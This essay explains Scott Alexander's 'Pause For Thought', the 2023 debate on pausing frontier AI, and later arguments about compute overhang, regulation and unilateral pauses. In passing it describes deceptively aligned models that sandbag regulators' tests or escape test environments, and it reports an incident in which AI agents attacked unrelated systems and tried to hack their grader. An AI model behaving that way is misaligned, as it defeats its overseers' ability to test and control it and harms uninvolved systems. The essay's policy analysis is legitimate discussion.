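# Scott Alexander's "Pause For Thought" and the 2023 debate on pausing AI

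## The 2023 debate and how the post surveyed it

Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published the essay *Pause For Thought* in October 2023. It summarized an online debate from the previous month, in which researchers and activists argued about whether the world should temporarily or permanently halt development of the most capable AI systems. Alexander sorted their positions into five proposals, summarized the arguments about each, and added his own guarded opinion.

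### The open letter

The debate started with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The letter was dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every important developer. If the companies would not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

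Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, strict enough that any system built under them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and independent experts would audit the work. The signatories also wanted governments to speed up work on new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. That is a lot to do in six months, and apart from the words "at least", the letter doesn't cover what should happen if the protocols aren't ready by then. Nine days later, the institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) that companies could keep selling systems already on the market and that most AI research could continue.

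Fortune (2023) reported that the letter had more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. The Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 by 5 May, and the total later passed 31,000. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize winner; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; the economist Daron Acemoglu; Elon Musk; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI. The institute's list of prominent signatories includes three DeepMind researchers but none of the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, the companies that would have had to do much of the pausing. Alexander thought the letter was a watered-down compromise that people signed to show support for some other measure. Nobody in the later debate defended the six-month pause itself.

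### Who took part

Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised the debate on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. The letter had turned attention to slowing AI as a way to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), though West doubted that it would stop anything. He loosely modelled the debate on Cato Unbound, an online journal of the libertarian Cato Institute in which invited writers answer one another's essays. Three essays would open the debate on 16 September, and one more would follow each day. Many of the writers would comment on each other's work, and Alexander would write the conclusion. West hoped the debate would give a clearer view of the options, though he did not expect agreement.

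Eleven people accepted, all as individuals. The dates and comment counts below come from *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, the EA Forum's index of the posts.

| Participant | Affiliation at the time | Posted (September 2023) | Subject | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Manheim | ALTER, an Israeli research nonprofit | 16 and 22 | What a moratorium should include; how one could fail | 10 and 4 |
| Nora Belrose | EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group | 16 | Why a pause would backfire | 167 |
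| Thomas Larsen | Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group | 16 | Policies for reducing AI risk | 15 |
| Zach Stein-Perlman | AI Impacts, a forecasting project | 17 | How to think about slowing AI | 9 |
| Rob Bensinger | Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety nonprofit | 18 | A reply to Manheim | 11 |
| Matthew Barnett | Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI | 19 | Whether a pause might never end | 73 |
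| Holly Elmore | Independent pause advocate | 20 | Taking the case to the public | 58 |
| Quintin Pope | Oregon State University | 21 | AI and the concentration of power | 16 |
| Anonymous researcher | A major AI lab | 25 | Pausing only under set conditions | 42 |
| Buck Shlegeris | Redwood Research, a safety research group | None listed | | |
| Anonymous professor | Not given | None listed | | |

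Shlegeris and the professor seem never to have posted, and Alexander does not mention either of them. Several people whom West had not announced also posted, including Aaron Scher, who questioned whether getting dangerous AI later is better at all. Alexander left some of the late participants out of his survey.

The debate involved a narrow group. Nobody in it spoke for a government or for China, and several essayists had to guess how China would respond. Alexander slightly overstated the group's agreement when he wrote that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous and might destroy the world. Belrose put the risk of catastrophe from failed alignment at only 1 to 2%, and Manheim was surprised to meet people who expected advanced AI to be safe by default.

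### The terms

A frontier model is one at or beyond the most capable level of its day. In the 2023 debate, this roughly meant a model trained with more computation than GPT-4. Developers passed that level long ago, so a ban set there now would cover models far behind the current best.

Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. It depends on how many chips a developer uses, how fast they are and how long they run. It appeals to regulators because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and governments can block from sale. But it is an imperfect proxy for danger, and people in 2023 were imprecise about what they were measuring. The letter used "more powerful" than GPT-4, the institute's FAQ used "larger", and Alexander wrote of more training compute. These measures stop matching once someone finds a way to train a better model with less compute.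 Compute is the more practical measure because a regulator can estimate it before a training run starts, whereas nobody knows for certain how capable a model is until it exists.

Alignment means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers or users intend. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Belrose quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who compares an aligned AI to a human assistant trying as hard as possible to do what the employer wants. Such an assistant can still make mistakes. Deceptive alignment means that an AI behaves well under observation while holding different goals. If that can happen, good behaviour in a test proves little about an AI's goals, and much of the debate depended on how likely people thought it was. Belrose saw real progress in the fact that companies had trained chatbots to be helpful and harmless. An objection in the comments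 on Belrose's essay was that this training only gets the model to play a nicer character. Alexander recorded the question as unresolved.

### What a pause would contain

Alexander found some agreement on what a pause would need to succeed. Participating governments would ban frontier models, for example any that took more training compute than GPT-4. Smaller models and new uses of existing ones would either remain legal or need approval from an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before companies may sell them. Governments would enforce the ban at home by monitoring high-performance chips. They would ban exports of these chips to countries outside the agreement and use the usual methods of treaty enforcement against those countries, as they do with nuclear non-proliferation.

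This outline focuses so heavily on chips because training a frontier model took an enormous number of them in one place. Even Gerald Monroe, a commenter on Belrose's essay who thought a pause hopeless, suggested that governments record the location of every cluster of 10,000 or more H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, and find any hidden clusters by their heat or power consumption. He wanted this register instead of a pause, so that the labs could continue at full speed.

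The outline puts governments first, unlike the open letter, whose signatories appealed to the companies first and to governments only as a fallback. Supporters of a pause mostly had in mind a multilateral one that rivals would join and could verify. Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, endorsed Manheim's call for an agreement among countries and international corporations, although he wanted a far more complete stop than Manheim did.

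Beyond this, the participants disagreed about whether such a pause could work, whether it would do good or harm, and when it should begin and end. Even among those who thought a pause could work and would do good, some wanted to start at once and others wanted to wait until AI was close to dangerous. Some would lift the pause when a regulator was ready, and others saw no date when they would be willing to lift it.

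The liveliest exchange about whether a pause could work was between Monroe and Manheim, who debated precedent. Monroe argued that the great powers had built thousands of nuclear weapons and signed limits only when they tired of paying for them. He wrote that no very powerful technology that was quickly useful, profitable or of military value had been effectively banned in 150 years, and he offered to bet up to $1,000 that Manheim could not name one. Manheim named human cloning and CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals that industry had to replace with costlier substitutes. He conceded that neither was exactly what Monroe had in mind and thought the bet too vague to settle. He also pointed out that treaties had kept nuclear weapons to a handful of countries.

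The CFC case seems weaker than Manheim made it, since industry had a substitute for CFCs and nobody has proposed one for frontier AI. His better point was that he wanted to ban only systems whose developers could not show them to be safe, not the whole technology. In a later essay, which Alexander quotes at length, Manheim wrote that Monroe's nuclear analogy had convinced him a full moratorium was harder to get than he had argued, though he still did not think it close to impossible.

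### Arguing past each other

Exchanges like this were rare. Alexander complained that most participants "posted their manifesto and went home", and he named the comments under Belrose's essay as the exception. The comment counts mostly support this. Her essay drew more than twice as many comments as any other in the debate, though Barnett's and Elmore's also drew responses.

Even there, much of the discussion was about what kind of pause was being proposed. Manheim accused Belrose of attacking a "giant straw man". He wrote that she had assumed the pause would be a temporary measure imposed by some countries, when he and others had proposed a stop-gap on the way to international regulation. He was more annoyed because she had seen two other essays explaining this a week in advance. Manheim had himself written, and Belrose agreed, that an immediate temporary pause could not be monitored or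 enforced, and that a country or company halting alone would give an advantage to the least responsible developers.

She replied that she understood his position but did not believe a global agreement would follow from calling a pause a stop-gap. Without one, she argued, the world would be left with the partial pause she had described. She then added a note at the top of her essay calling her opposition "disjunctive", meaning that she thought a global pause was very unlikely and would be harmful if it did happen.

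Manheim was right that nobody in the debate was asking for a few countries to stop for a while and then lift all limits. Belrose was entitled to judge a campaign by what governments would probably do in response, which may differ greatly from what the campaigners proposed. But these are different questions. Showing that a 'half-adopted' pause would be bad does not show that a full one would be, so Belrose needs the other half of her disjunction to reject the full version.

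In the retrospective essay Alexander quotes, Manheim said the misleading terms surprised him most, because many opponents "were opposed to something different than what supporters were interested in suggesting". He also came to think, partly because of Belrose, that the great majority of the differences were about predictions rather than values. People who expect alignment to go well oppose pausing, and he thought most of those who expect it to go badly would accept evidence that a particular system was safe. He found this heartening because evidence would keep coming in.

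The confusion over terms continued after the debate. Alexander later wrote a satirical dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, in which a supporter keeps proposing a mutual, enforceable agreement with China and an opponent keeps replying that America cannot pause alone. The supporter says that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, and quotes the activist group PauseAI, which asks for a treaty that China also signs. This describes the campaigners fairly, but one of the proposals in Alexander's 2023 survey was a pause that the leading lab could, in theory, carry out by itself.

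### The five proposals

Alexander dealt with the muddle by giving each position a name.

- Simple Pause: companies stop training larger models now, for a fixed period such as six months.
- Surgical Pause: developers wait until just before AI becomes dangerous, then stop for slightly less time than their rivals would need to catch up.
- Regulatory Pause: work on frontier models stops until an agency exists that can license or monitor them.
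- Total Stop: governments ban the building of more capable AI, with no end date.
- No Pause: development continues at its current rate.

Elmore objected to this list in an email to Alexander, saying he had relied too much on opponents' framing when he distinguished a mere pause from a regulatory one. She wrote that campaigners mostly want a long pause, during which alignment research might succeed or effective regulation might arrive, and which would at least keep people alive if alignment turns out to be impossible. In her view, the Regulatory Pause and the Total Stop are the same demand, and which one it becomes depends on what researchers and governments achieve during the pause.

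## A six-month pause and a pause timed to the danger

### Why nobody defended six months

One reason no one defended the six-month pause was that it would have changed little. Alexander reports in *Pause For Thought* that most people expected the companies to need more than six months of preparation before training their next big model anyway, so the ban would have forbidden something no company was about to do.

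Alexander thought the world would end up a little worse off. Unused computing power would have built up during the pause, so the next models might be a sudden leap. Any rival that ignored the pause would have gained ground, and the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey. The one benefit he saw was six more months for researchers to learn how to control AI and for society to prepare. He thought this benefit was real but that the Simple Pause was a poor way to get it, because researchers would spend the time on weaker models than those available later, and politicians would have no plan for using it.

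These complaints don't fit together very well. If no company would have trained a big model in those six months, the pause would hold nothing back, so it wouldn't cause a leap at the end or let rivals gain ground. The six-month pause was probably closer to useless than to harmful.

### Compute overhang

The worry about a sudden leap is called compute overhang, and it matters much more for longer pauses. AI improves partly through better training methods and partly through more and better chips. A ban on large training runs does not stop chip production, and it does little to stop work on algorithms, because researchers can test many of their ideas on small models. When the ban ends, companies can immediately train a much bigger model than any before it, skipping the intermediate models they would otherwise have built.

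Alexander worried that AI progress could skip intermediate steps after a long pause. When progress is gradual, developers encounter each new kind of failure in a model only slightly stronger than the last and can fix it there. After a long pause, they might encounter several at once in a system far stronger than any they have handled.

The size of the leap depends on what keeps growing during the pause. Training compute for notable models doubles about every five months, according to Stanford's 2025 AI Index figures, cited in Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026). That is about 5.3-fold a year. Luke Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that the world's total AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If companies kept spending the same amount and only got better chips for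 it, growth would be far slower. The last row below assumes that chip performance doubles every two years, the usual statement of Moore's law.

| What keeps growing | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, at its usual rate | 2.3 times | 5.3 times | 28 times |
| The world's stock of AI chips | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| Chip performance alone | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |

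After six months, the overhang is small even on the highest estimate. After two years it could be very large, but only if companies keep buying chips they cannot use for big training runs. Alexander explained the overhang by Moore's law, but that accounts for only the smallest row, and most of the growth comes from spending. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

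The pseudonymous LessWrong writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, thinks this spending would not survive a pause. Investors are easily frightened, wolajacy argues, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter" and leave Moore's law as the only thing pushing AI forward. Wolajacy intends this as an argument against pausing, but if it is right, it also removes most of the overhang, so opponents of a pause can't use both objections at full strength. A short pause with a known end date would probably not scare investors much, but chips would have little time to pile up. A long pause would give chips more time to accumulate but may well stop investors from funding their purchase.

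Alexander also assumed that a pause would slow algorithmic progress only "very slightly". The closest thing to a test of this is a forecast in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) by Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, delaying a pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training) by six weeks, while research continues, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

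That supports Alexander's assumption, though it is a model's output, not a measurement. It also weakens the case for using a training pause to gain time. Lifland expects more from requiring companies to wait before using each new model in their own AI research. Keeping the wait at just 14 days as AI takes over more of the research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks.

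So a pause meant to buy much time now has to restrict research as well as large training runs. Limits on research are harder to enforce. Joe Carlsmith (2026) points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that inspectors can watch chips much more easily than they can watch people working on algorithms. Each new algorithm also lets developers do more with whatever computing power escapes the ban.

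### Choosing when to stop and for how long

The Surgical Pause aims to use a limited delay just before AI becomes dangerous, when alignment researchers have the strongest models to experiment on. Pausing earlier uses up lead time (how long a rival would need to reach the leader's present level) that would be more useful later. In Alexander's example, the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the right length for a pause is 1.9999 years.

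That leaves a margin of about 53 minutes. Alexander was not serious about the decimals, and he noted that supporters want to be very conservative, since nobody may know how near the danger is or how long the lead is. Suppose the leader believes it is 24 months ahead and stops for 18, which looks cautious. If the true lead is 12 months, the rival catches up two-thirds of the way through the pause and the leader ends up six months behind. If the leader instead believes it is 12 months ahead when it is 24 ahead, and stops for nine, it ends up 15 months ahead but has given up most of the time it could have spent on safety.

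These calculations assume the rival keeps a steady pace. A rival that sees the leader stop might invest more and speed up, or slow down if it had been copying the leader's work.

The anonymous lab researcher in the debate wanted to replace the guess about timing with a test. Developers would have to stop when standard evaluations showed that a model had reached a set level of some dangerous ability. For example, they could be required to stop when a model completed 80% of the steps needed to replicate itself without human help, with 80% reliability. They could continue once they had shown that the resulting risks would not arise. The researcher thought this would win wider support than an immediate ban, because nobody would have to give up what they are already doing. As evidence of danger accumulated, people might also accept a longer pause.

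The researcher admitted that overhang and racing count against this kind of pause too, but expected them to matter less, partly because AI progress would have slowed by then. That slowdown has not happened. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he attributes this mainly to AI's growing ability to help build the next generation of AI.

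Manheim also objected that international agreements take years to negotiate, so governments that wait for alarming test results will start too late. This is a good reason to negotiate early, but not to pause early, since governments could agree now on a trigger for a later pause. Carlsmith similarly argues for "building the brakes", meaning that societies should give themselves the option to stop in case the evidence gets worse.

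A test also changes how the pause ends. The Surgical Pause ends when a rival gets close, whether or not anyone has made the AI safe. A commenter on the EA Forum found this absurd, arguing that if an AI could kill everyone, the pause should last at least until the AI is safe, and that no bloc benefits from being the one that destroys the world.

The same commenter disliked Alexander's phrase "bad actors (eg China)", and argued that frontier AI was being built by companies rather than governments, and that most of these companies had their headquarters in the US or Britain. Some people in San Francisco openly wanted AI to replace humanity, while the Chinese government had so far done more to restrain AI than the American one. These are fair points about the wording, but the leader still faces the dilemma of what to do when its time runs out, whichever country the careless rival is in.

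Stein-Perlman offered a reason to care about the lead that doesn't depend on China being worse. In an email that Alexander printed as a footnote, he wrote that he wanted the leading labs to be few and friendly, so that they could coordinate and avoid racing near the end. This mattered more to him than Chinese values or the safety of Chinese labs. Since some leading labs would be Western in any case, he preferred all of them to be in the West, ideally in the US. On this view, a pause that lets another lab catch up does harm even if that lab is just as careful, because every later agreement then has to include one more lab.

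He also described how racing and overhang could combine. The US might notice China catching up and end a pause early, and its companies would rush to use the computing power that had built up. Some people might have planned for the pause to last while advanced AI arrived slowly, through better algorithms or small permitted increases in compute. They would instead get the sudden leap they had hoped to avoid.

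### Whether researchers need stronger models

The case for waiting depends on alignment research going better with stronger models. In the comments under her essay, Belrose argued that researchers who worked before there were interesting AIs to study had been wrong and had led the field into dead ends. Her example was Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Daniel Filan, another commenter, replied that Bostrom had got some things right and had described something like the direction of current research. Alexander thought Bostrom's theory was useful but most of his practical guesses now looked outdated.

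This leaves open whether researchers in 2023 needed anything better than GPT-4. Alexander had asked only a few, who told him they still had enough work to do with it, and he wanted to see a broader survey.

Amodei, on the other side, thinks pausing "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models give researchers an almost endless supply of valuable material to study. One of his examples is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them.

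Amodei is probably right that some problems only show up in stronger models, though as the head of a company that built such models, he has an obvious interest in thinking so. The researchers Alexander spoke to could also be right, since they could have had plenty to work on in 2023 and still missed the problems that matter most now. But Amodei's argument for having waited doesn't justify waiting longer. If current models offer almost endless material, researchers don't need stronger ones for a pause to be useful.

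### Slowing down by a year or two

Amodei wants companies to improve their models more slowly, but he did not ask for a pause. He thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use the time for alignment. He considers this urgent because of the Hugging Face incident, and worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

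Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, which Anthropic has committed to on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The plan has the same timing as the Surgical Pause, but Amodei hopes coordination will let Anthropic and the United States keep their leads instead of using them up.

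Dave Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf himself was less impressed. He asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race. A leading company has something to gain from a slowdown that preserves the current order, but it also has the most to lose by slowing down alone.

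By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei was more specific. He still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but he proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable new model is allowed to help improve its successors. A regulator could lengthen it substantially. Lifland welcomed the idea and estimated that, even on generous assumptions, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. At its initial length, this measure alone would provide much less than an extra year or two.

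### How much lead there is to spend

In 2023 Alexander thought America could manage a weak pause without falling behind, since China had so far "just copied US advances". If that were still true, it would greatly strengthen the case for a pause, because China would have nothing new to copy once America stopped. Cathy Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the US since 2022 and about 10% to China. That is a large American advantage, but it does not show whether China is still copying.

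A Surgical Pause depends on the length of the lead in months, which a sevenfold advantage in chips does not measure. A country with fewer chips can still follow closely if imitation is easier than discovery. The same newsletter describes a test in which GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that anyone can download, broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It did so by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that America's lead over China is "nowhere near that long".

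A company that pauses alone has an even shorter lead, because its nearest rivals may be in the same country. The pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, believes that Anthropic is in effect planning a Surgical Pause. Anthropic would race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, use its lead for alignment research, and then continue. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. That is far shorter than 1.9999 years, though more alignment research may now be possible in a month if AI does much of the work.

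Amodei rejects this kind of description. He writes that his strategy does not mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", and that Anthropic wants to show by example that responsible practices are possible. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

### Alexander against stopping alone

In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, Alexander's fictional supporter of a pause offers to criticise anyone who really wants one country to pause alone. Alexander did something close to this himself in his autumn 2026 essay *Against SURA*. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is his term for the view that companies which take alignment seriously must stop even if the race will go on without them, that their employees should quit, and that countries should restrict AI whatever their rivals do.

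Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, sets out the argument before attacking it. Alexander's first choice is Plan A, a global pause. He doubts that it will happen, and thinks that a large share of the futures in which humanity survives come from the fallback, Plan C. Plan C depends on the leading companies being ones that care about alignment. Persuading exactly those companies and their staff to stop might make a global pause slightly more likely, but it would ruin the fallback. (He suspects it would not even help with the global pause.)

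In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes how Plan C would go. The careful companies race to widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one AI safe. They release it "at the last possible moment" before the less careful companies catch up. This is the Surgical Pause with companies instead of countries, and it has the same weaknesses. The companies have to know how long their lead is, and they have no good option if the AI still isn't safe when the lead runs out.

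In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) thinks Alexander picked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, and moves people to alignment and products instead of firing them. If the other companies don't follow, it resumes training.

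This limits the loss from failure to the length of the trial. The obvious weakness is that rivals who expect the company to give up can wait. But Irving also has a good reply to those who would rather have companies promise to pause only if others do. To keep such a promise, a company must act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies seldom do, so just stopping may be easier.

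Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a global pause is the best outcome and that the world should also prepare for not getting one, and he calls this Alexander's strongest point. He doubts that every step towards a global pause harms the fallback plan. He thinks a company that stops completely might harm it, but he expects reasonable pressure for a pause to help both plans. He also argues that AI developers need a very good reason to continue with something that might kill everyone.

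Buterin's objection is moral. He had long admired Alexander for arguing that people should fight with weapons that work better for the side that is right, such as logical debate, and avoid ones that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Racing to build superintelligence first seems to him to be the second kind. To Buterin, Plan C is the same as openly nationalist calls for America to win the race, because both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys" and should therefore accelerate. If every group acted on that belief, they would create the race Alexander wants to avoid.

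Ben Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander's answer. Alexander repeats that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He accepts that the companies might fail to arrange one, but he rejects the idea that when bargaining fails, people should press the better side to surrender. He would not ask Ukraine's soldiers to desert because war is evil, or ask a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

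Pace responds with analogies of his own. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens raises a militia to overthrow the government before they do, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the militia or arrest it too. In another, a company that works on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than a competitor's.

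The two sets of analogies differ on whether the better side's weapon is dangerous to everyone. Ukraine's artillery does not threaten to destroy Ukraine, but a superintelligence might destroy everyone, including the company that built it. Alexander's comparisons fit if a careful company's lead gives it a much better chance of building a safe AI, and Pace's fit if the careful company would probably fail too.

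## A pause until regulation is ready and a total stop

A Regulatory Pause lasts until a government agency is ready to decide which models companies may build, whereas a Surgical Pause ends when a rival gets close. The value of a Regulatory Pause therefore depends on what that agency could do.

### An agency to approve models

Manheim wanted governments to act domestically before they reached any international agreement. They would register every model larger than GPT-3, along with its training data, its intended uses and the abilities its developers expected. Experts would sort future models into those nobody may build, those that need approval and those anyone may release. He also wanted every country to immediately pass a law that, starting in 2025, would ban systems larger than GPT-4 unless an international body had reviewed them. No country passed such a law. The ban on each dangerous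 kind of model would have no end date, but regulators could relax it once safety experts agreed that models of that kind were safe.

Larsen worked out the American side in more detail. He wanted the government to be able to see what AI companies were doing and to stop them if necessary. A federal agency would track advanced chips, protect whistleblowers and license the most advanced models. In an emergency it could order a company to stop, or temporarily halt all dangerous development, subject to later confirmation by the President and Congress. Developers of weather models, self-driving software and most other harmless systems would only have to fill out a short form. No single measure identifies the dangerous models, so the agency would consider computing power, size, cost and predicted ability. It could change these criteria faster than Congress passes laws.

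Alexander presents Manheim and Larsen as supporters of a Regulatory Pause, but neither wanted companies to stop first and wait for the agency. Manheim wrote that he had not seen a concrete pause proposal he could support. Larsen opposed a pause at that point because he thought companies would use it to stockpile chips and improve their algorithms. He wanted the world to build the capacity for a long pause later.

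One commenter on Larsen's plan suspected that some disagreements about it came from different expectations of how good the regulator would be. An agency should have wide powers if it can tell safe models from dangerous ones, but it will do damage with those powers if it can't.

### Which way regulators fail

Alexander's argument for regulation in *Pause For Thought* works even if the regulator is bad. He thinks that when regulators fail, they usually do so by preventing good things along with the bad. American medicines are mostly safe, though he believes hundreds of thousands of people have died waiting for approvals. San Francisco approves so few houses that it rarely approves a bad one. If AI regulators behaved the same way, progress would slow enormously or stop, and the AI they did approve would be safe. That tradeoff is poor if the worst AI can do is send spam, but reasonable if AI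 might destroy the world.

His other example is nuclear power. He wrongly claimed both that the United States had had no major nuclear accident since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work in 1975 and that the commission had prevented anyone from building a plant until 2023. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. The commission calls this the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power, although the small release of radioactivity had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

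Dozens of reactors also opened after 1975, most of them already under construction when the commission began. The two at Watts Bar in Tennessee, begun in 1973, opened in 1996 and 2016. But after 1978 the commission approved no new reactor for construction until 2012, when it approved the one in Georgia whose opening Alexander had in mind. The commission was only partly responsible for this gap, since high costs and slow growth in electricity demand had led utilities to stop ordering reactors.

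A weaker version of the argument holds. Regulation helped make American nuclear power slow, expensive and quite safe. But the worst accident happened in a reactor the commission had licensed. The containment building held, and the commission tightened its rules afterwards. A regulator can learn from the first serious failure only if people survive it.

Regulators also sometimes approve things they shouldn't. The US Federal Aviation Administration left much of the safety checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, and two crashes killed 346 people. Larsen worried that AI companies could capture their regulator, so he proposed strict conflict-of-interest rules and an office within the agency to criticise it publicly. The risk seems higher for AI than for housing, because much of the expertise an inspector needs is inside the companies.

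### Models that could fool the regulator

Unlike a drug, an AI might behave differently when it is being tested. If regulators tested whether a model could hack a computer or spread copies of itself, a deceptively aligned model could fail on purpose. Even an overcautious agency would approve such a model, because it would have no evidence of danger.

Testing an AI might be dangerous. An unapproved drug can sit harmlessly in a laboratory, but a sufficiently powerful AI might escape from a walled-off test environment or do harm from inside it. The agency would then have to decide whether to allow a training run before it began, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. If the agency refused every run it could not show to be safe, it would in effect impose a Total Stop.

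Alexander traces both fears to the account of AI risk developed by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For people who doubt that account, he thinks regulation has two advantages over a ban. It may last longer, since many industries stay heavily regulated forever and hardly anyone complains, and it might occasionally allow a little safe progress.

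### How long a ban could last

Bensinger, who works at MIRI, does accept that picture. He thinks researchers have little idea how to make smarter-than-human AI safe and would need decades to find out, probably by developing kinds of AI that people can understand better. Manheim objected that if one company or country stopped alone, the least responsible developers would gain. Bensinger thinks this hardly matters, because a careful company that cannot align its AI does no more good by building it than by shutting down.

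Bensinger therefore welcomed even short voluntary pauses, as long as governments used the extra months to arrange something better. Manheim replied with an example in which people have a 50% chance of learning to control AI during three years of steady progress, but only a 10% chance if a two-year pause is followed by 18 months of rapid progress. The pause would then be a mistake unless the three steady years were almost hopeless too. Bensinger thought they were, but Manheim could not see how anyone could be so sure. Manheim has the stronger argument, but his example counts only against short pauses, and both men preferred an indefinite international moratorium.

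Alexander doubts that such a moratorium could work for more than a few decades. One problem is that export bans would slow countries that refuse to join only until they could make good enough chips of their own. After that, stopping them would take what he calls a "diplomatic miracle" or coercion. He mentions Israel's sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as an example of coercion short of war, but great powers that sabotaged each other's chip industries would risk a much wider conflict.

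Better algorithms are another problem. Larsen estimated that the computing power needed to build a dangerous AI falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 100 after five years and about one after ten. Chips also improve, and if their performance doubled every two years, one chip would be enough after a little over seven years.

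This is too pessimistic about a real ban, since both kinds of progress would slow if companies could no longer profit from them. Alexander tried an online forecasting tool that predicted an AI "singularity", or runaway technological change, in 2040. Even when he drastically restricted computing power, he could not push the date past 2070. To delay it further, governments would have to keep lowering the limit on unsupervised computing power. Alexander imagines them allowing only computers from 1990, and later only punch cards.

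The alternative is to restrict research as well. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI described a treaty under which an international body would ban large training runs and limit research. The body could punish violators by imposing sanctions or destroying their infrastructure. Scher acknowledged that inspectors would have trouble distinguishing harmless AI work from dangerous work.

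### Taking the case to the public

Elmore wanted campaigners to make the case for a pause to ordinary voters. She cited 2023 polls in which 82% of American adults wanted AI developed slowly and deliberately, and 51% to 61% supported a pause, depending on the wording. Safety advocates had concentrated on persuading companies and officials privately, and she thought outside pressure would make that work easier. She had seen this in animal welfare, where one group praised the meat company Tyson for investing in cell-grown meat while another campaigned against the company.

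Elmore also saw slow government as an advantage. US federal agencies take an average of 3.4 years to complete an environmental assessment of a major project, and she thought a similar delay would be very welcome if dangerous AI might be only five years away. Alexander made the same argument about regulators, but Elmore wanted the delay for its own sake.

Elmore didn't want campaigners to wait until AI was nearly dangerous, as supporters of a Surgical Pause would. She argued that nobody knows where the danger begins and that winning public support takes an unpredictable amount of time. She also argued that a pause starting at the edge of danger leaves no room for violations. This last point seems especially strong, since a single cheater could then build the dangerous AI that the pause was meant to prevent.

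She recognised that a public campaign could turn AI into a party-political issue. Such a campaign can also attract people whom no organisation controls. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a 2026 attack linked to a man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat of the campaign group PauseAI. The group condemned the attack and all other violence.

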